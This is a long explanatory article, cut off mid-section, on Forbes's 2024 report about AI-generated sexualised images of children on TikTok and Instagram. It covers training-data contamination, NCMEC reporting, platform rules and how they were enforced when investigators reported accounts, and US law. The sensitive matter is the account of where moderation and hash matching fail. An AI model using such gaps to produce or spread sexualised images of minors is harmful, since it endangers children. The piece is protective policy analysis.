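# Forbes's 2024 report on AI-generated sexualised images of children on TikTok and Instagram

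## What Forbes reported in 2024

In 2024 Forbes reported that AI-generated pictures of young girls in suggestive clothing were circulating openly on TikTok and Instagram, where they drew sexual comments from adults, mostly older men. Much of the imagery showed no nudity and no real child, and press coverage described it as a legal grey area. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, deleted the accounts and posts that Forbes had found. People continued to disagree about whether platforms should remove pictures that break no law, and about which images of invented children should be illegal.

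This second-hand account draws on two published summaries of the Forbes article: *AI-generated child images on social media attract disturbing attention*, from the digital policy news service Digital Watch, and a shorter piece by the technology site Stealth Optional. They agree on the main facts but differ on whether the images were legal. Digital Watch described the images as not illegal, while Stealth Optional wrote only that some of them were technically legal, because the girls were fake and not nude.

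Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal imagery of the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child, though the exact legal boundary differs by country. A synthetic image is made wholly or partly by an AI model, and may show an invented child or alter a picture of a real one. Most of what Forbes described was sexualised but possibly lawful imagery, meaning pictures that present a child suggestively through clothing, pose or caption but may fall short of the legal definition of CSAM. It is unclear whether these pictures were lawful, because neither summary mentions a court or prosecutor who had ruled on them.

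### How such pictures became cheap

Until about 2022, making a realistic picture of a child who did not exist required skill in digital art or photo editing. Text-to-image models removed that need because they generate a new picture from a typed description, often within seconds.

Most of these tools are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to a very large collection of captioned images and adjusting a neural network until it can predict and subtract the noise. To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, using the user's text to guide each pass, until an image emerges. The same program can alter a picture of a real person by starting from an existing photograph with some noise added.

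In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2024) singled out 2023 as a year of significant technical advances in image synthesis. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American companies' reports of suspected child exploitation, says the technology became mainstream that year. Its policy brief, *Briefly*, cites the tools' being widely accessible and easy to use as part of the danger. Some models, including Stable Diffusion, were free to download and ran on a home computer with a good graphics card. Each additional picture cost almost nothing to make, and one person could fill an account without photographing anyone.

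The technology has advanced since Forbes's report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a significant improvement in the realism and complexity of generated images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, examined the tools that offenders use. Its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) found that single applications now do what used to take several, with minimal effort and no technical expertise.

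Both summaries of the Forbes article also mention a December 2023 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. The study found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular models. This finding is serious in itself because the images show real victims, but its connection to the Forbes pictures is looser than the summaries imply. Neither summary identifies the software behind the accounts, and a model can learn to draw a clothed child without abuse imagery, from the ordinary photographs of children that are all over the web.

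### The accounts and their audience

According to Digital Watch, some of the girls in the pictures were as young as five, though this can only be an estimate from appearance because the girls are AI-generated. The pictures showed them in provocative outfits, and the child-safety experts who commented on the pictures considered them highly sexualised even without nudity.

One popular account had about 80,000 followers, and its posts had nearly half a million views across TikTok and Instagram. That is a large audience for an account of this kind, but views are a weak measure of interest because one person can account for many of them and both apps show posts to people who never searched for them.

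The comments are stronger evidence because people choose to write them. Forbes found sexual remarks about the girls under the posts, mostly from older men. At least one commenter acknowledged that the girl was not real, so not everyone in the audience was fooled by the images. The summaries are less clear about how Forbes established the commenters' age and sex. Names and profile pictures on social media are easy to invent, and the comments don't show who the many silent viewers were.

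Forbes also saw some users move from the comments under a TikTok slideshow dated 13 January to private messages, which almost nobody outside the conversation can read. Child-safety experts feared that people with a sexual interest in children use posts of this kind to find one another and go on to trade illegal material. The move to private messages is consistent with that fear, but the summaries contain no account of what the men wrote to each other afterwards, and no case in which a contact made under one of these posts led to an exchange of CSAM or to the abuse of a child.

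Forbes reported that recommendation systems made the imagery easier to find. These systems rank posts by how likely a user is to watch, like, share or comment, and they learn from what that user did before. Someone who lingers on one of these posts will probably be shown more. Because the ranking depends largely on the amount of engagement, a busy comment section can raise a post's ranking whatever the comments contain. The systems can therefore bring together people who want the images as well as spread them. The summaries don't separate views that came from recommendations from views by people who looked for the images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

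Digital Watch went further than this evidence allows when it wrote that the content "worsens online child exploitation". Forbes looked for a type of content and described what it found. That can prove that the images existed, that they were publicly visible, and that adults responded to them sexually, but not what the commenters did offline. Because the sample wasn't random, it also can't show how common the images were among the billions of posts on the two platforms. It now looks less likely that Forbes had found only a few isolated accounts, because the Spanish non-profit Maldita found similar content on TikTok in late 2025, as the US broadcaster KION reported.

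### The deletions and the duty to report

TikTok and Meta removed the accounts and posts that Forbes had identified, and both said that their rules already banned such content. Neither company defended the pictures as acceptable because they were lawful. However, one of the accounts had about 80,000 followers and was removed only after Forbes enquired about it.

Federal law had not forced the companies to act. The US Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), usually cited as section 2258A, requires an online company to send a report to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible" after it obtains actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offence. The company may also report an offence that seems to be planned or imminent, but it doesn't have to. The section does not require companies to search for offences, so a company that never scans its service and hears nothing from its users has nothing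 to report. A company that knows of an apparent offence and wilfully fails to report it faces a fine.

A company that knows it is hosting CSAM must report it and cannot leave it up, because distributing and possessing the material are crimes. If a picture falls short of CSAM, the company has no duty to report it and does not face that criminal risk, so whether the picture stays online depends on the company's own rules. NCMEC wanted such images removed even if they were lawful, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection wanted companies to look beyond automated moderation, at how people share and follow this content.

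The comments also appeared to fall outside the reporting duty. The 2024 REPORT Act extended the duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking, but NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes enticement as involving communication with someone the offender believes to be a child. That description doesn't cover a man who writes a sexual remark under a picture of an invented girl for other adults to read.

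NCMEC, a private non-profit organisation, acts as a clearing house for reports of suspected child exploitation. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes these reports from companies and the public. Its analysts review and label the files, try to work out where the offence took place and make the reports available to the police. American companies have users everywhere, so the system serves much of the world. In 2025, 77% of the reports concerned uploads by people outside the United States.

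NCMEC also helps companies find and remove material, but its two main tools were built around known files and real victims. The first is a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of individual files. An analyst adds a fingerprint only after at least three reviews have confirmed that the file is CSAM. Companies can then choose to compare uploads with the list, a method known as hash matching. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to more than 12 million fingerprints. The list does not cover newly generated images or images that fall short of CSAM. The second tool is the removal notice, a request that a company review a particular image. NCMEC sends these notices for sexually suggestive images below the CSAM threshold only if they show an identified child victim, which rules out images of invented children.

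### The scale known at the time

NCMEC's *Generative AI CSAM is CSAM* (March 2024) states that the CyberTipline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, the first year it tracked them. This was the best available figure for AI and child exploitation in the United States when Forbes published. NCMEC had told Reuters that the problem was nascent and would grow, according to Sight Magazine's *US receives thousands of reports of AI-generated child abuse content*. In the first quarter of 2024, the CyberTipline received about 450 such reports a month, only slightly more than the 2023 average of about 390.

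The figure of 4,700 counts reports, rather than images or offenders, and covers CSAM and "sexually exploitative content" that involved AI. More than 70% of the reports came from mainstream social media and storage services, which NCMEC took to mean that most companies making AI tools were not reporting at all. The CyberTipline's form also had no checkbox for AI content until October 2023, and few companies used it afterwards. By the end of 2025, companies had flagged just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The 4,700 was almost certainly too low, even as a count of the AI-related reports the CyberTipline had received.

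In October 2023, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported that it had found over 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts judged about 3,000 of them criminal under UK law. People had to seek out that forum, whereas Forbes was describing TikTok and Instagram, two of the most popular apps in the world, both heavily used by minors.

Later totals are much higher than the 2023 figure, but they are hard to read as a trend. In *The Growing Concerns of Generative AI and Child Sexual Exploitation* (December 2024), NCMEC put the number of reports over the previous two years at more than 7,000 and warned that these were only the cases it knew about. It later counted 67,000 reports for 2024 alone. NCMEC attributes part of that rise to changes in reporting, because more AI companies had begun sending reports and some now included text prompts and files that users had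 uploaded as a starting point.

The total for 2025 was 1.5 million reports. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services, which had detected possible CSAM in training datasets and supplied nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. Of the remaining 400,000 or so, about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and more than 145,000 concerned users who had uploaded an existing CSAM file to an AI tool without a text prompt.

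These totals are a poor guide, in any year, to the kind of pictures Forbes found. Companies had to report only apparent crimes, so a company that considered a picture of a clothed, invented girl lawful had no obligation to report it to NCMEC. An account like the one with 80,000 followers could have grown for months without adding to the 4,700 reports.

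## Child-safety groups: remove the images even where they are lawful

NCMEC wanted platforms to remove lawful pictures of this kind, but a platform has to recognise them first. A classifier, which is a model that judges new content by its features, usually scores one file at a time, and a picture of a clothed girl may look much like a photo from a clothing catalogue. An account that posts many pictures of girls to an audience of adult men is more clearly a problem, but a reviewer has to examine the followers and comments too to notice it. According to Digital Watch, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that works to get abuse imagery taken offline, recommended wider checks, and this is the practical argument for them.

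The groups have said far more about illegal material. NCMEC argues in its policy brief that AI-generated CSAM is harmful whether it is fully or partly synthetic, and that the law should ban its production, possession and distribution as it does for other CSAM. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2025), Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection tools for investigators and technology companies, calls for developers to build safeguards into their systems from the start and for states to clarify their laws. In October 2026 the IWF (2026) called for EU action. It had found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

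All three positions concern sexual abuse imagery, and neither NCMEC's brief nor Thorn's article discusses pictures of clothed, invented girls. Most of the evidence for removing lawful pictures therefore comes from research on explicit ones. The case for removal involves four claims: that the images normalise sexual interest in children, that they give offenders a place to meet and lead on to illegal material, that they may derive from pictures of real children, and that they take up investigators' time.

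### Normalising sexual interest in children

NCMEC states that AI-generated CSAM normalises the abuse and exploitation of children, while Thorn writes only that it can. Some survivors told NCMEC they feared that such material would fuel offenders' interest in abusing real children.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Caoilte Ó Ciardha is a researcher at the University of Kent, John Buckley used to head child safety at Google, and Rebecca Portnoff is a vice president at Thorn, though she wrote in a personal capacity. They review seven kinds of harm without collecting new data, drawing on charity and police reports, news stories, position papers and academic studies, some of which predate today's image generators.

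They describe two routes into offending. Some heavy users of pornography grow used to it and look for more taboo material, which an AI tool can supply on demand. Other people have a sexual interest in children but hold back out of conscience or fear of the law, and they may see a picture with no real child in it as a safe exception. Earlier research found that people who use CSAM tend to play down the harm rather than openly endorse abuse, and a synthetic image makes that easier. The paper cites a British survey in which 40% of adults believed AI-generated CSAM was legal or weren't sure.

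This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlational. The most relevant study in the review, published by Insoll and colleagues in 2022, was an anonymous survey of CSAM users on the dark web. Those who used the material more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to seek direct contact with children. Viewing the images may have made them more likely to seek contact, or people with the strongest interest may have done more of both, and this kind of survey can't separate the two explanations. Many respondents feared that their own use would escalate, which deserves to be taken seriously as testimony but doesn't measure escalation. Everyone in the sample already used CSAM, so the survey also can't show how people start.

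The research gap is larger for the pictures Forbes found. Ó Ciardha and colleagues define AI CSAM as "any sexually explicit visual depiction of a child", which leaves out clothed girls in suggestive poses. They report no study that tested such pictures, and neither NCMEC's brief nor Thorn's article cites one. This evidence doesn't show whether seeing these posts strengthens a sexual interest in children, weakens it or has no effect.

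### A place to meet

Forbes described the images as "magnets for many with a sexual interest in minors". The best test of whether non-explicit pictures attract such people used photographs of a real child. New York Times reporters ran it for *On Instagram a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (2024), to find out why a merchant's jewellery advertisements on Instagram had drawn an unwanted audience. They opened two accounts and paid to promote the same photos without any text. The photos showed a five-year-old girl in a tank top with her face turned away.

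The reporters aimed the advertisements at people interested in topics such as childhood, dance and cheerleading, an audience that Meta's tools estimated to be mostly women. The posts still drew convicted sex offenders, along with other men who wrote sexual messages or whose accounts indicated a sexual interest in children. A picture doesn't have to be explicit to attract such men. The test can't show whether AI-generated pictures of girls attract them equally well, but the comments Forbes found suggest that they attract some.

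It is harder to establish that the posts lead people to illegal material. KION reported that Maldita found links under similar TikTok videos to Telegram chats that offered CSAM for sale, so the sellers presumably expected to find customers there. Ó Ciardha and colleagues quote a 2024 IWF report in which some offenders discussed sharing AI images with non-offenders as a "gateway" to real CSAM. These findings are evidence of what sellers and offenders were trying to do, but they don't include a count of viewers who followed a link or moved from suggestive pictures to illegal ones.

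Even so, this is the strongest reason to remove lawful pictures. It applies to invented children as much as to real ones, and it holds even if the images don't change what anyone wants, because a post can do damage by bringing together people who already have a sexual interest in children. But deleting a post may only send its audience elsewhere. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after a deletion.

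### Real children behind the pictures

A synthetic image can involve real children because developers trained the model on images of them, or because a user set out to depict a particular child.

The main evidence on training data is a Stanford study from December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which tried to measure the role of CSAM in training Stable Diffusion. It examined LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images that the non-profit LAION had compiled from a broad crawl of the internet.

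David Thiel, then the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, explained his team's method in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The team did not view any abuse images. It first submitted the links that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be unsafe to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches and removed errors. The team then searched the dataset for images conceptually similar to the confirmed cases, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. To find uncatalogued images, it also ran a Thorn classifier and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian Centre. Finally, it compared hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

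The search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside bodies validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is fewer than one in a million of the dataset's links, but each confirmed image records the abuse of a real child. The count is a minimum because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

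The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* goes further and states that developers trained models directly on this material. That is very likely right, since the early models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the images scored as unsafe, where Thiel found most of the CSAM. It is less certain how much the abuse images changed the models' output, because a model trained on ordinary photos of children and on adult pornography can combine the two without processing an abuse image. Thiel's report acknowledges this and concludes only that the CSAM "likely does still exert influence", with repeated copies of an image reinforcing the likeness of particular victims.

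LAION withdrew the dataset and later released it again with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Neither step affected the models already in circulation, which Thiel thought were responsible for most of the harm. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion for download.

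Later detections suggest the problem extends well beyond one dataset. Besides the 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services in 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 about CSAM that companies had found in training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the volume of Amazon's reports raised questions about where the data came from and what safeguards were in place. Amazon did not disclose its sources, but said it scans training data to remove known CSAM and is not aware of any case of its models generating such material, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Its reports are evidence of what web-scale data contains, but they don't prove that a finished model learned from it.

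All this is a good reason to clean datasets and withdraw old models, but a weaker reason to delete a particular picture of a clothed girl.

The evidence is more direct for images that use a real child's likeness. Users can adapt a model to depict a particular child, or alter an innocent photo. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in cases of AI-generated CSAM across 2024 and 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). These children suffer humiliation and fear even though the sexual act in the picture never happened.

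Those cases involve nude or sexual images. A suggestive picture can also copy a real child's face, and a viewer who doesn't know the child can't tell. Some of the girls in the images Forbes found may have been based on real children, but there is no public evidence that they were.

### The cost to investigators

When police can't tell whether a picture is real, they have to assume a child may need rescuing. Thorn compares finding victims to looking for a needle in a haystack that AI is making bigger. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that offenders can edit a real abuse image in ways that hide the details investigators use to identify a child or a location. The reasoning is sound, but their review contains no figures for hours lost or rescues delayed.

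The number of AI-related reports is a poor measure of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because companies ticked the CyberTipline form's single AI checkbox for very different things. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that without further detail, a known abuse image in a training dataset, a newly generated image and a text request that produced nothing all look the same on the form. According to the technology blog Techdirt, nearly 80% of the reports with this label in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM.

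NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025. About 7,000 of them, or one in 3,000, were known to concern people who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. The real share is probably higher, because NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports, as EconoTimes noted. But vague reports also waste analysts' time, and clearer forms would reduce that problem without removing any images.

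The burden on investigators is a reason to delete lawful pictures but not to report them routinely. Deleting a picture of a clothed, invented girl adds nothing to NCMEC's queue, but reporting every such picture makes criminal cases harder to find.

### The claim that invented children harm nobody

Opponents of a ban argue that a picture of an invented child has no victim, and some add that it could replace worse material. Either argument could be true without the other. The philosophers Moen and Sterri explored both in 2018, before the current generation of image tools. Ó Ciardha and colleagues found few academics who outright support the claim that such pictures replace worse material, but they report anecdotally that some people in technology companies treat sexual images of fictional minors as a lower priority because they seem less harmful.

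There is some evidence for substitution. In a 2011 study of the Czech Republic, Diamond and colleagues linked wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues treat this result with caution because the researchers didn't control the change in access, and other changes in the country at the same time could explain it. However, the dark-web survey that supports their own position is no better at establishing cause, because it only compares people who may have differed from the start.

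Child-safety groups mainly reply that generating these images is not comparable to harm reduction for drug users. A clinic can supervise a patient and measure the dose, but a person generating pictures alone at home is unsupervised and can make each one more extreme than the last. The groups also argue that much of the material has victims, because it depicts real children or comes from models trained on abuse images.

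These are good reasons to doubt that substitution would work, but they are not a test of it. The paper acknowledges that evidence of a direct link between harm-minimising beliefs and offending is "scant", yet concludes that its case rests on "well-established mechanisms" of risk. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence on escalation, though not for the harm to children whose likenesses offenders use. The paper leaves room for research into whether carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, could help some people avoid offending. NCMEC is less open to the idea and says claims of a therapeutic purpose contradict expert opinion.

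Substitution is an especially weak defence of posts on TikTok and Instagram. It concerns a private outlet for someone who already has a sexual interest in children. A public post also reaches people who don't have that interest, puts those who do in touch with one another, and appears on apps where many users are children.

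## The platforms: the rules already forbid it

Meta and TikTok forbid AI-generated sexualised images of children, whether or not the images break any law, and TikTok also cites removal rates of 97% and 99%. In 2025 and 2026, journalists and researchers tested the bans by finding accounts, telling the companies about them and recording what happened.

### What the rules cover

Meta bans the sexualisation of children, "both real and AI-generated", according to its statement in *Instagram Is Full of Openly Available AI-Generated Child Abuse Content* (2025), an investigation by the Brazilian news outlet Nucleo. The company also removes Instagram accounts dedicated to innocuous images of children if captions or comments dwell on the children's appearance, so a reviewer can act against an account without deciding whether any single picture is sexual. Since 18 July 2025 Meta has also been able to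 disable Instagram and Facebook accounts that like or save child abuse content, according to Open Terms Archive, which records changes to companies' terms.

TikTok's rules on synthetic images have become stricter and then looser. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) barred AI-made media showing a real young person, but allowed realistic scenes with invented people if the user labelled them. From 17 May 2024, *Integrity and Authenticity* (2024) barred all AI-generated "realistic-appearing people under the age of 18", however they were dressed. TikTok's (2024) definition of CSAM from the same date included highly realistic AI-generated content and the "sexualization of a youth body".

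TikTok's current wording is narrower than the ban it replaced. It bans "accounts focused on AI images of youth in clothing suited for adults", or in sexualised poses or with sexualised facial expressions, so an AI-generated child in ordinary clothes no longer breaks the rules automatically. The change took effect on 13 September 2025. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, reproduces the guidelines in full with that effective date and a release date of 14 August. toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the text, recorded the same two dates on 21 August 2026. The news site Malaysiakini dates the update to 7 October 2025, which looks like a mistake.

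Other parts of the 2025 guidelines still apply to single posts. TikTok bans sexualised AI depictions of anyone, and its definition of CSAM covers anything that sexualises a young person's body. TikTok removes images of young people wearing only underwear or lingerie. If a young person's clothing merely outlines intimate body parts, the post can stay online, but TikTok doesn't recommend it in the For You feed, the app's main stream of videos. Images of a child in a swimsuit at a pool are allowed.

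TikTok says it doesn't remove content just because someone finds it arousing, and that it infers the creator's intent from "bios, hashtags, captions, and sounds". This keeps TikTok from deleting a family's beach video over a stranger's comment. But the list doesn't include viewers' comments, which in the Forbes case were the clearest sign of what the pictures were being used for. Meta's rule does take comments into account.

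### Why a new picture is hard to catch

TikTok checks uploads against lists of hashes from NCMEC and the IWF, and uses detection tools from Microsoft, YouTube and Google. But hash matching finds only known files, so it misses newly generated pictures.

That leaves classifiers, and the company has to decide how high a score must be before it acts. According to TikTok's filing, automated systems review videos before they appear, remove those they rate as violations with high confidence, and pass doubtful ones to human moderators. The systems may also send a video to moderators once it has many views.

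To catch the kind of picture Forbes found, the software has to estimate how old the girl looks and detect whether the picture presents her sexually. An AI-generated girl has no actual age, so nobody can check the estimate. The sexual element may be in the pose, the caption or the rest of the account. If the company acts on lower scores from the software, it catches more of these pictures but also deletes more ordinary photos of children, such as holiday photos, which are far more common.

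Classifiers for abuse images are also hard to train. Carolina Christofoletti, a researcher at the University of São Paulo, told Nucleo that they have to learn from illegal material, which only a few institutions in the world are allowed to hold. She suggested that software look for childlike facial proportions together with signs of sexualisation, instead of trying to map every AI image. The shortage of training data should matter less for clothed pictures, since platforms can train classifiers on lawful posts that their moderators have already removed.

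It is sometimes easy to tell that a picture is synthetic. All the accounts in Malaysiakini's investigation carried an AI label or mentioned AI in a hashtag or description. Technical difficulty can explain why a platform misses an account for a while, but not why it leaves the account up after a report.

### What happened after the reports

Nucleo began its investigation in January 2025 with the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism. Its reporters started from a website that hosted AI-generated abuse material and found an Instagram profile connected with it. They went on to identify 14 accounts that posted sexualised AI images of teenagers or children and had hundreds of thousands of followers in total. They contacted Meta in mid-March, and the company removed 12 of the accounts.

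Meta confirmed that it had acted because of Nucleo's information, so its own systems had not dealt with those 12 accounts. It did not answer when asked whether its hash-based tools could identify AI-generated images. The result shows that Meta will apply its rules to such accounts when a journalist asks about them. An ordinary user's report may get less attention, but Nucleo didn't test this.

The Spanish group Maldita found sexualised AI-generated videos of children on TikTok through test accounts that it uses to monitor harmful content. On 2 December 2025 it tested the app's reporting tool by flagging 15 accounts and 60 videos as "sexually suggestive behavior by youth", as Duffy reported in *Videos of sexually suggestive, AI-generated children are racking up millions of likes*. The accounts had nearly 300,000 followers and had published 3,900 videos.

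Three days later TikTok replied that 14 of the accounts broke no rules and that it had restricted the other. It found no violation in 46 of the videos and removed or restricted 14. Maldita appealed. TikTok upheld every decision on the accounts, in each case exactly 30 minutes after the appeal. It removed three more videos and restricted another, leaving 42 of the 60 unrestricted.

TikTok's filing says that appeals go to content moderators. The wait was half an hour in every case, which seems unlikely if a person examined each account, although a moderator could have made the decisions earlier and the system could have released them on a timer.

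Duffy reports that the videos TikTok left online included AI-generated girls posing suggestively in lingerie, which TikTok's guidelines explicitly ban. Carlos Hernández-Echevarría, who led the research, told her, "This is not nuanced at all." Some of the 60 videos Maldita reported may have fallen within the rules, and outsiders can't check them all. By the following Wednesday, at least one account and one video that TikTok had cleared were no longer online, and 13 of the 15 accounts were still active. TikTok did not comment on the findings.

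Malaysiakini got a similar response in 2026. During a two-month investigation, it identified 22 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated minors in suggestive situations, 20 featuring girls and two featuring boys. On 13 March it reported the 17 that were active. TikTok cleared all 17 in about 30 minutes, and they were still online 78 hours later.

The wording of those reports may have made them less likely to succeed. Malaysiakini chose the category "nudity or sexual activity" and described the accounts as containing underage sexual intercourse, grooming and abuse. A moderator who looked for intercourse and found clothed figures dancing might have closed the case. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Maldita had used a category that fitted its videos much better and TikTok still cleared almost all of the accounts.

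On 16 March a Malaysiakini reporter took the same complaints to Malaysia's communications regulator, which forwarded them to TikTok and closed the case on 3 April. By 17 June only one of the 22 accounts was active. The regulator says TikTok removed most of the reported content after the two were in contact. Some owners may have closed their own accounts, and five of the 22 were already inactive before Malaysiakini filed its reports. Still, if the regulator is right, TikTok didn't need a new rule to remove much of the content it had earlier cleared within half an hour.

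The investigators' findings show that TikTok's reporting system repeatedly failed on accounts that almost exactly matched what its rules forbid. They don't show that Meta enforces its rules better than TikTok, because Nucleo approached Meta as a news organisation, while the 30-minute decisions came from TikTok's ordinary reporting system. The findings also can't be used to calculate an error rate for either platform, because none of the investigators drew a random sample.

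### Subscriptions and links to other services

According to Desmarais, in *Thousands of AI videos featuring sexualised minors shared on TikTok, report finds*, Maldita's full sample was larger than the set it reported, with more than 20 accounts, over 5,200 videos and 550,000 followers. Some of the accounts sold AI-generated videos and images through TikTok's own subscription service. Malaysiakini found two accounts that charged US$4 a month.

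The reports differ on TikTok's share of this money. Desmarais puts it at roughly half, while Malaysiakini cites a TikTok page where the company promises creators 70% to 90%. Either way, TikTok stood to earn money from accounts that its rules prohibit. Some of the account holders had also used TikTok's AI Alive feature to turn still AI images into videos.

When Maldita's researchers sent direct messages to the accounts, some replied with links to websites that sold sexualised AI images of minors for 50 to 150 euros. The researchers bought nothing and reported the websites and 12 Telegram groups to the Spanish police. At least six of the accounts Malaysiakini found linked to YouTube or other websites, where some of the material explained how to make AI-generated CSAM. TikTok's *Accounts and Features* (2024) already prohibited links to content that would break the platform's guidelines.

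Two of the 14 Instagram accounts in Nucleo's investigation sent followers to WhatsApp or Telegram groups where people shared links to folders of CSAM showing real children. The reporters entered one WhatsApp group, with more than 150 members, through a website associated with an Instagram profile. The group continued after Instagram removed the profile, and closed only after Nucleo questioned its administrator. Members then turned up on Telegram. This is a single case, but it supports the worry that deleting an account can leave its audience intact.

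### What the 99% measures

TikTok says it proactively removed 99% of content that broke its rules on nudity and body exposure, and 97% of content that broke those on AI-generated material. These percentages are not shares of all the rule-breaking content on the platform, so they don't mean there was little left for Maldita to find.

In *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines* (2025), Sandeep Grover, TikTok's head of trust and safety, wrote that automation takes down over 85% of the content the company removes, "and 99% of that content we remove before anybody reports it to us". The general 99% figure is a proactive removal rate, the share of removed videos that TikTok took down before any user reported them. It doesn't count videos that TikTok never removes.

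Two invented platforms show how much this leaves out. Each receives 10,000 videos that break its rules.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed before any report | 990 | 9,405 |
| Removed after a report | 10 | 95 |
| Never removed | 9,000 | 500 |
| Proactive removal rate | 99% | 99% |
| Share of all rule-breaking videos removed | 10% | 95% |

Both platforms can advertise 99%, although one has missed 18 times as many videos as the other.

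A platform can also keep its rate higher by rejecting valid reports. Suppose users of Platform A report 1,000 of the 9,000 videos it missed. If the platform wrongly clears them all, its rate stays at 99%. If it correctly removes them all, it has removed 2,000 videos in total, only 990 of them before a report, and its rate drops to 49.5%. Likewise, the 42 videos that TikTok left up after Maldita's appeals did not lower its rate.

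TikTok's software does catch a great deal. Between April and June 2025 the company removed 189 million videos, about 0.7% of all uploads, and found 99.1% of them proactively, according to The Himalayan Times. That leaves about 1.7 million removed after a report. According to TikTok's filing, over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 had no views at the time, but this percentage, too, counts only what the systems caught.

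Raw totals are no easier to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported that removals of rule-breaking AI content in the European Union fell by 53% in the first half of 2025, to fewer than 25,000. Over the same period, the number of videos that creators labelled as AI-generated grew by 36%, to more than 8.7 million. Users may have broken the rules less often, or TikTok may have found a smaller share of the violations. To tell which, someone would have to take a random sample of the videos still online and count the violations.

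### Removing the comment but keeping the account

Maldita later tested how TikTok moderates text, which is easier to judge than the apparent age of an AI-generated girl. In May 2026 the group looked at comments under videos of real children and reported 106 of the comments to TikTok as illegal. Sixty offered to sell, give away or exchange CSAM, and 46 asked for nude pictures of children. Maldita.es' *TikTok agreed with 99% of our reports of child sexual abuse* reports that TikTok removed 105 of the comments, three of them only on appeal.

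The comments came from 99 accounts, and 95 were still active 72 hours after the reports. TikTok may have banned some of them later. But it says that it issues "permanent bans on the first strike" for showing or facilitating CSAM, and by removing the comments it had accepted that they broke its rules or the law. In its 2024 guidelines, TikTok stated that it "will" ban an account for a single severe violation, but it weakened this to "may" in the 2025 version.

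Maldita also reported 40 videos that invited minors to join chat groups on other services, where members shared sexual images of children. TikTok removed 11 of them, or 28%, and restricted one. Maldita had reported these videos as breaches of TikTok's own terms, and the comments as crimes under Spanish law. That distinction may have affected TikTok's response, because under the EU's Digital Services Act a platform can become liable for illegal content if it doesn't act quickly once it knows about it. An open offer to sell abuse images is also easier to recognise than a video whose purpose becomes clear only when someone follows a link.

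## The law: where a synthetic image becomes a crime

A platform can delete a picture that breaks its rules, but to punish someone for it, American prosecutors need a criminal statute that covers the picture and is consistent with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Those statutes usually don't cover a picture of a clothed, suggestively posed child who is entirely fictional.

### What counts as child pornography

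American statutes still use the term "child pornography". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256, applies it to an image of "sexually explicit conduct" if a real minor took part in the production, if it is a computer image indistinguishable from one of a real minor, or if someone made or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. Explicit conduct means sexual acts or the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area.

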